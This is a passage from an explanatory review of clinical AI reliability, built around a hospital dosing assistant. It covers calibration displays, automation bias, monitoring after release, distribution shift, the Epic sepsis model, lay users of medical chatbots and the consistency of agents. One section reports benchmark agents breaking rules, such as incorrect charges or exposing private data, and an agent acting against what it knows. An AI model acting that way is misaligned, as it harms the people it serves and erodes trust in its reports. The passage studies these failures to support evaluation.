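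Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

None of the uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. People who saw word-by-word uncertainty agreed with the model more often (73% compared with 67%). Those who saw uncertainty for each step searched the web for fewer questions (25% compared with 34%), perhaps because the display felt like a check. The model's confidence may be part of the reason the displays didn't help, since the researchers deliberately didn't select answers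 with good uncertainty scores, and a better-calibrated display might have worked better.

Poor calibration misleads people in both directions. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that participants tended to accept wrong advice when the AI expressed high confidence and to reject correct advice when it expressed low confidence.

People can learn to correct for this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was right. They improved with practice, even when the AI was more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, as well as when it was simply overconfident or underconfident. But they learned from repeated feedback, and a nurse may never find out which doses were wrong.

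Passing doubtful questions to a person brings a similar problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people received 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so selecting for low confidence did find many real errors. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, where a human check is most needed, the gain was 5 points and not statistically significant.

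### Errors that arrive without a warning

The 20 wrong answers that the detector doesn't flag may be more dangerous than one would expect from their number, because a nurse may treat the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. *MDEF-AI*, a theoretical paper on clinical decision support, calls this "AI omission trust" and predicts that it grows as clinicians trust a system more.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, showed radiologists chest X-rays with results from a pretend AI system. The system wrongly reported that the X-rays of four patients with lung cancer were normal. The radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings of these X-rays without AI, and in 21% to 33% with the false result, depending on how the system presented it. The analysis included only five radiologists,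 so the exact percentages are very uncertain, but the increase was statistically significant for every form of presentation.

Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions on accuracy but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group.

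AI help can still improve results overall. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.90 with AI, even though they followed the system in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem.

Whether the dosing detector helps therefore depends on how many errors the nurses would have caught without it. Suppose they normally catch 50 of the 100 wrong answers. With the detector, they check every flagged answer and catch 80, but accept all the unflagged ones, so the number of errors that reach patients falls from 50 to 20. If more careful nurses would have caught 90 on their own, the number rises from 10 to 20. The hospital could find out which case applies by giving its nurses simulated requests with planted errors, some of them unflagged, and comparing how many they catch with and without the detector.

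## Detecting decline after release, when the truth arrives late or never

A hospital that has tested its dosing assistant and fitted a detector knows how well both worked before release. Afterwards, the pharmacists who labelled the test answers return to their usual work, and nobody marks most of the assistant's new answers right or wrong. A patient who got too little of a drug may get worse a week later, and the staff may never connect the decline to the dose.

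According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the AI tools they deploy. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of heart-scan software, cites a study in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

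### Checking only some of the answers

The labels available after release often come from cases someone chose to check. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) discusses this selective labels problem in lending, hiring and medicine. A bank learns who repays only among its borrowers, and a hospital learns a test result only for patients a doctor decided to test.

The detector flagged 80 of the assistant's 100 wrong answers and 990 of its 9,900 right ones. Pharmacists who check only flagged answers will find an error rate of 7.5%, although the true rate is 1%. If the assistant then starts giving some outdated doses with high confidence, adding 200 errors that the detector doesn't flag, the true error rate triples to 3%, but the pharmacists still find 7.5%.

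Checking a random 5% of the unflagged answers would expose the change. In about 450 checks, the pharmacists would find one error on average before the change and 11 after it. Each error found represents 20 unflagged errors, so the estimated total would rise from 80 + 20 = 100 to 80 + 220 = 300.

Ulichney and Coston generalise this correction to a model moving to a new hospital. Each checked case counts in proportion to

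(1 / chance of being checked) × (frequency in new hospital / frequency in old hospital)

In tests on hospital records, a refined version of this estimate tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for selective checking or only for the change of hospital. But the estimate works only if every kind of case has some chance of being checked, and that chance depends only on recorded information. If pharmacists check a dose because the nurse sounded worried, and nobody records this, the weights will be wrong, and there is no way to tell directly from the data that this has happened.

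### When the questions change and when the answers change

Distribution shift after release can take two forms. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. In conditional shift, the right answers to the same inputs change. Many monitoring tools include a drift alarm, which compares recent inputs with earlier ones and so can detect only changes in the inputs.

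Suppose the dosing assistant is right on 95% of requests, and 10% of requests concern antibiotics.

| Period | Antibiotic requests | Right on antibiotics | Right on other drugs | Right overall | Drift alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Silent |
| Pneumonia outbreak | 40% | 95% | 95% | 95% | Sounds |
| New antibiotic doses adopted | 10% | 45% | 95% | 90% | Silent |

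Suppose a hospital monitors a model with an alarm that detects changes in the questions nurses ask. The alarm sounds during an outbreak, even though the model's accuracy holds. When the hospital adopts new antibiotic doses, nurses ask the same questions as before, so the alarm stays silent while the error rate doubles. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also criticizes standard drift tests for ignoring a model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes an alarm based on disagreement between models and designed to ignore harmless changes, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions about how the data change.

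A change in inputs lowers accuracy if it brings more cases that the model handles badly. If the assistant is right on 95% of adult doses and 65% of newborn doses, and newborns rise from 1% to 10% of requests, overall accuracy falls from 94.7% to 92%. The hospital can calculate the drop from old labels by giving the newborn cases more weight. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this method, called importance weighting, and notes the common assumption that the relation between inputs and right answers hasn't changed.

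Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, studied a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases in 2020, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and the alert counts alone can't show whether the model had become less reliable.

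### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled answers. The simplest is to average the model's confidence, which works if the model is calibrated on the new cases. A common refinement subtracts the overconfidence measured before release. If the assistant was 97% confident and 95% accurate in testing, and its average confidence this month is 94%, the estimate is 92%. This assumes the two-point gap hasn't changed.

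*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy as the share of its answers with confidence above a cutoff.

1. Measure accuracy on labelled cases from before release, say 95%.
2. Find the confidence level that 95% of those answers exceed, say 0.62.
3. Count the share of new answers above 0.62. If it is 91%, the estimated accuracy is 91%.

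The same cutoff must give the right total on the new cases, though some answers above it can be wrong. In the original tests, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

A third approach treats the rate at which two models disagree as an estimate of their error rate. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If they make the same mistake on half of these, each is wrong alone on 5%, so they disagree on 10% and the estimate is correct. If they share nine in ten of their mistakes, they disagree on only 2%, so the estimated error rate is 2% instead of 10%.

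Language models share many mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Agreement between such models would make them look more accurate than they are, unless the hospital measured the proportion of mistakes they share and that proportion stayed the same.

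None of these methods would detect the new antibiotic doses in the table. The assistant receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, and a second model that learned the old doses still gives matching answers. The estimates therefore all stay at 95% while actual accuracy falls to 90%.

### Why an assumption is unavoidable

Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, unlabelled data can determine its accuracy only if some assumption about the shift fixes how inputs relate to correct answers. Their proof uses an example in which the same unlabelled data are consistent with two different error rates.

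Suppose a hospital flags every patient with a fever as infected. Half its patients are infected, and 90% of infected patients have a fever, as do 30% of the others. So the rule is right for 80% of patients, and 60% of all patients have a fever. Later, the share with a fever rises to 78%.

Infections may have become more common, with fever still as frequent as before among infected patients and among uninfected ones. In that case, 80% of patients are now infected, and the rule is right for 86% of patients (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7). Alternatively, fever may have become more common, with infection rates unchanged at 75% among patients with a fever and 12.5% among those without. The rule is then right for only 78% of patients (0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875). The temperature records are identical in both cases, so the hospital has to test some patients for infection to know whether its rule has become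 better or worse.

### How accurate the estimates are

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to estimate performance without labels in 6,572 settings, including skin photographs from other clinics and scans from other machines. Uncorrected average confidence consistently overestimated performance after the data shifted. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of corrected accuracy estimates on three image classification tasks.

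| Method | One correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, temperature-scaled | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Average confidence minus the old gap | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 4.4 | 3.5 |

An average error of 3.5 points is small enough to detect a 20-point drop in accuracy, but too large to detect a dosing assistant's accuracy slipping from 99% to 97%. Some errors were also much larger than the average. When the new images came only from the two classes that were rarest in training, the estimates were off by an average of 27.0 points with one correction for all classes and 21.7 points with a separate correction for each class.

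These were image models, and the researchers leave broader tests on general-purpose models to future work. They say their tool works best when the equipment or site changes but the patients and the meaning of the labels stay the same. For more severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of new cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

The model behind the 2020 alerts came from Epic Systems, a major supplier of hospital software. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

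In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Of the alerts, 12% were for patients with sepsis.

The discrepancy was not necessarily a decline. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes it to the reference labels in a University of Michigan account, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

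The timing of the predictions matters just as much. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the original model in three ways on 77,582 hospital stays. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the version Epic released in 2022 on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

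| Study | Version | Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | Original | Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | Original | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | Updated | Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
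| Wong and colleagues | Updated | Also before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80–0.90 |

The original model seems to have relied partly on signs of doctors' suspicions, such as orders for tests and antibiotics. When Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after those orders, the model performed slightly worse than chance. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded that organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model helped patients.

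The updated model is clearly better, but its results still vary between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to use a cutoff of 14 and Emory Healthcare a cutoff of 37, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. At those cutoffs, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUROC also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives them no reliable score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, a gap that a hospital relying on the published AUROC could easily miss.

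Even these labels leave out untreated cases, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert could also prompt clinicians to take those steps, which would help make the alert count as correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the update, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

Successful treatment makes a model's alerts look less accurate than they were. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop a complication without treatment, and treatment prevents 20 of these. The records then show that 20% of the alerts were right, not 40%. In simulations reported in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65% lower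 than the true share, although the model hadn't changed. Withholding alerts for randomly chosen patients would give unbiased figures but could put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues correct the figures mathematically instead, which requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works.

### What to sample and label by hand

A monitoring plan needs a source of labels as well as alarm thresholds. The example plan in *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, reviews calibration and subgroup AUROC every quarter. It requires a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or if the condition becomes more than 10% more or less common. Calculating a current AUROC requires labels for recent cases.

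The dosing assistant is easier to monitor than the sepsis model because a pharmacist can check its answer against the current drug list without waiting for the patient's outcome, which treatment can change. The hospital should mainly check a random sample of all answers, including those that were confident, unflagged and accepted by the nurse. Pharmacists should look up the dose before they see the assistant's answer. The hospital should also sample extra cases from newborns and other rare or high-risk groups, then weight each group by its share of all answers when it calculates the overall error rate. The smaller the rise in errors it needs to detect, the more answers it has to check.

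Using another model to label the sample is cheaper, but when real errors are rare, the labelling model's mistakes can outnumber them, just as faults in an answer key can. The hospital can correct the estimated error rate if it knows how often the labelling model passes wrong answers and rejects right ones. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that these rates can differ between a conveniently chosen set and actual use, so pharmacists also need to check part of the random sample. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cautions against deploying a model as a judge without validating it on labelled data.

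The hospital also needs a fixed set of questions to rerun whenever the model or its instructions, documents or tools change. Pan and colleagues count errors on such "sentinel" cases as a sign of drift. Pharmacists have to update the answers whenever the drug list changes.

The hospital should record how many requests the assistant handles. A rise from six reported errors in March to twelve in June does not show a decline in performance if the number of requests has doubled and staff are just as likely to report an error. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions when self-driving cars left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The four companies ranked differently by raw count than by count per mile, and Waymo's slight improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for extra variation from month to month.

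## When the model has the right answer and the outcome is still wrong

Pharmacists who check the dosing assistant's answers learn how often it gives the right dose, but not how often patients receive it. A nurse might forget to mention a patient's kidney disease, or misread a correct answer. If the assistant can place orders itself, it might answer a question correctly and then order something else. Several recent experiments measure how often people or agents still fail when the model has what it needs to succeed.

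### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

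Each participant played the patient, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

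The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times. The table compares those results with what the models wrote in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

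On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as those of the people using models, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

When naming conditions, people using the models failed in more than 65% of cases, while the models alone failed in about 5%. A small error gap was therefore no evidence of a good outcome on this task. Even a model that never missed a condition on its own would have prevented few of these failures unless it also communicated better.

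When choosing a course of action, people using the models were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. But the models alone were right in only 56.3%, so much of this failure is an ordinary error gap. Choosing the right course of action also matters more for safety than naming the condition, because someone who can't name a bleed in the brain but calls an ambulance still gets the right care.

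### Where the answer got lost

Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario.

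Participants also dropped relevant conditions between the conversation and their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

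The models also made mistakes they might not have made with the full scenario. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

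A nurse knows more medicine than most of these participants, so the effect is probably not the same size in a hospital. But a nurse still has to decide what to tell the assistant and what to do with its answer. Testing the assistant on complete questions and grading its replies doesn't measure how well the nurse makes either decision.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often use medical exam questions to estimate how well a model will do in practice. Bean and colleagues selected questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and used 236 that covered the same conditions as their scenarios. They made 30 comparisons between a model's exam score and its users' results on a scenario. The exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. Exam scores and users' scores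 were also largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

Another common method replaces the user with a second model that plays the patient. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose a correct action in either all ten conversations or none.

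The simulations did not even predict well which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated GPT-4o users did ten percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users chose the right action only about three points more often. For naming conditions, simulated and real users' results showed no relationship for any of the models. A developer could therefore get good results from both kinds of test and still not know whether a model would help people.

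### Newer models and better results

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve, but say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the participants were not ill or frightened. The trial therefore shows that there can be a large difference between how a model performs alone and how it performs with users, but it does not establish how large that difference is today.

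Some later evidence is more favourable. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with access to a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with access were correct, compared with 0% of those without. Medical students may be better than the public at describing a case and judging suggestions, and a rare disease leaves more room for a model to help.

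Results for doctors are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either of the two later trials. Meta-analyses from 2026 find that doctors with a language model do better on average than doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the analyses report a substantial risk of bias.

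The design of the system may matter as much as the model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients often don't know which symptoms are important, and that an AI system for the public will need the same skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the stage before anyone has put the problem into a clear question. Xi (2026), in a summary for the website 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study in which people who used a platform built to assess symptoms became less uncertain and sought more appropriate care.

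A much larger trial may help settle whether newer models do better when the public uses them. The registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses and decide on care, according to Veeva's copy of the registration. No results appear to have been published yet.

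### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An agent that carries out a task by itself doesn't depend on a user to interpret its advice, but it can still fail in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have correct answer keys and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They measured four aspects of reliability separately from accuracy.

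| Aspect | What the researchers measured | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five identical runs had the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remained after tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions | Close to the maximum on failures and formats, uneven on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched the success rate and separated successes from failures | Better calibration; better discrimination on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
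| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the violations were | Fewer violations |

For each task, outcome consistency depends on p, the share of runs that succeed:

Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It falls to 0.36 if four succeed, and to 0.04 if three do. All the models had low outcome consistency, so an agent that could do a task often failed when it tried it again. This happened even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness.

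Robustness is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75. Many agents handled real technical faults well but did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Sensitivity to rewording is the more worrying weakness for a hospital, because nurses phrase the same request in many ways.

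The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months it rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. On GAIA, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models.

The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

Safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity

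where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that committed a serious violation, such as exposing private data, in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and serious violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they tested each agent with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another model judged the safety violations. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures, and running the models at zero temperature may have made them look more reliable than they are in normal use.

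### Whether enough capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could be perfectly calibrated.

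Their own consistency formula shows that the objection works only when a model is nearly perfect. If an agent's average success rate is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little. At 80% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it has to be measured separately.

Under this formula, an agent that fails a task every time has a consistency of 1. If a better model succeeds half the time, its consistency on that task falls to about zero, although it is more useful. Part of the flat trend in consistency may therefore come from tasks that models used to fail every time and now sometimes complete. This could also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they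 have more ways to solve a problem.

Higher consistency does not always make a system safer. Suppose requests are spread evenly over 100 drugs, and two dosing assistants each answer 90% of them correctly. The first always gives the wrong dose for the same ten drugs, while the second makes an independent error on one request in ten, whatever the drug. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first kind of system because its users can work around a fixed set of failures. A hospital that knew which ten drugs were affected could block requests about them.

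If the hospital doesn't know which drugs the first assistant gets wrong, the second assistant may be the better choice. A majority vote over five of the second assistant's answers would be right more than 99% of the time, but voting wouldn't help the first assistant because its errors repeat. A consistency score therefore helps a hospital choose a remedy, but doesn't determine which system is safer.

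### Reporting that a path is blocked and taking it

An agent may also have the information it needs and act against it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, using a simple game in which the agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The agent sees the whole grid at every step, so it never lacks information.

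The researchers examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. For each one, they asked the model in a separate query about the same grid whether that direction was blocked, and its answers were correct in all three cases. An evaluator who tested the model only with questions would have found neither an error gap nor an honesty gap in these cases.

Three cases can show that this failure happens but not how often. The separate query may also have brought out information that the model didn't use when it chose its move. A larger analysis gives some support, though. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 occasions when the model's preferred move changed while it was reasoning. At least one of its answers about the current grid changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these (2.1%). On 161 occasions the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those, all six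 of its answers about the grid stayed correct.

They also define a numerical belief–action gap. Probes estimate the model's internal representation of its position, and a second method infers from its past moves how much it values each position. The gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in cell A and a 20% chance that it is in cell B. If moving right is worth 5 from A and 0 from B, its expected value is 4. If moving up is worth 1 from A and 5 from B, its expected value is 1.8. If the model moved up, the gap would be 4 − 1.8 = 2.2.

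The average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to move immediately to 0.27 when it could reason first. The probes read the agent's position less accurately after reasoning, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model representing the grid more accurately. But the method for inferring values was weak. It predicted 45% of the model's moves with reasoning and only 29% without, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the drop in the gap may therefore reflect the method's better fit with reasoning.

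When the researchers added a sentence to the model's written reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct, the model usually switched to that move, including in most cases where it had given its original move a probability of at least 95%. A targeted change to its activations produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random change. Finding the right information inside a model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model will act on it.

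Asking an agent to explain its choice doesn't remove the problem. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between two options described by four features, such as two drugs described by their efficacy, safety, durability and ease of adherence. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's choices, then used it to infer which feature had driven each new choice.

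The statistical model correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the choices followed a pattern. But the feature a language model ranked as most important matched the one the statistical model inferred only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches may be errors in the statistical model, which mispredicted about a fifth of the choices. Still, a pharmacist who approves an order because the assistant cites safety can't assume that the recommendation was based on safety.

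A hospital that lets its AI assistant place orders has to test the orders themselves, because sensible explanations and correct answers to questions about doses are only indirect evidence of whether the orders are right.

### Correct facts and faulty reasoning

A model can also have every relevant fact and combine them wrongly. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) attributes 64% to 72% of the hallucinations that remained in the models' answers to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than to missing knowledge.

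For example, a patient stops taking one antidepressant on 20 February, and the assistant correctly states that 14 days must pass before the patient starts another. It then approves a start date of 2 March, only ten days later. The patient's record supports the stop date, and the drug list supports the 14-day rule. The only wrong claim, and the one that could cause harm, is that this patient can start on 2 March. A fact-checker that searches published sources for each claim would find nothing about it.

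If most remaining errors are of this kind, teaching a model more medical facts may not help much. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, reports that 76.6% of general models' responses were free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. The review suggests that narrow training can weaken a model's broader grasp of facts, but the comparison can't establish this because the two groups may also have differed in size or general ability. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a dosing assistant just because its developer trained it on medical text.

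The review also argues that fluent but faulty reasoning is especially dangerous because readers are less likely to suspect it. In the antidepressant example, a nurse who checked the 14-day rule would find it correct and might trust the rest. Redoing the date calculation would catch the error, and ordinary software can do that without a language model.

### Factual errors that do no harm

Conversely, a model with a large error gap can still be dependable in its job if the job never involves the facts it gets wrong. Suppose an assistant fails 30% of a broad pharmacology test, but all of its errors concern drugs that the hospital doesn't stock. If the software accepts questions only about stocked drugs, those errors never reach a patient. Rabanser and colleagues likewise say that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating envelope. The software has to enforce the restriction,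 though, because the test result still applies if nurses can type in any drug name.

Errors can also be harmless if something reliably catches them. Suppose one assistant gives the wrong dose 5% of the time, but the ordering software compares every dose with the permitted range for that patient and blocks 98% of the wrong ones. One wrong dose per 1,000 requests gets through. A second assistant is wrong only 1% of the time but has no such check, so ten wrong doses per 1,000 requests get through, ten times as many as with the first.

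People can also check a model's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their imperfect reliability because programmers review the code before using it. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. The popularity of coding assistants shows that many people find an unreliable tool worth using when they can review its work, though it doesn't prove that programmers catch the serious errors. Even some of the untrained users in the trial by Bean and colleagues noticed a model's mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

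A study of a Google chatbot shows how much can depend on supervision. At a clinic in Boston, 98 real patients described their symptoms to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment, while doctors watched each conversation live. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

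This is encouraging evidence about the chatbot with a doctor watching. It is weaker evidence about the chatbot alone, because up to 6% of the patients would have missed something a doctor thought they needed to hear. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the chatbot made patients better off.

A check helps only with errors it can detect. Ordering software that uses the same outdated drug list as the assistant will approve the outdated doses. Even with a current list, software that allows 2 to 20 mg will block a mistaken 50 mg dose, but unless it adjusts the range for kidney disease, it will also allow 10 mg for a patient who needs only 2 mg because of that disease. The hospital should therefore measure how many of its own assistant's mistakes the check catches, and count separately the mistakes that could seriously harm a patient.

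## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

If pharmacists check a few hundred of the dosing assistant's answers and find no mistake that could seriously harm a patient, the hospital still can't conclude that the assistant is safe. An assistant that makes such mistakes too often could pass the same check by luck. The rarer serious mistakes have to be, the more answers the pharmacists need to check without finding one.

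### Errors weigh more than right answers

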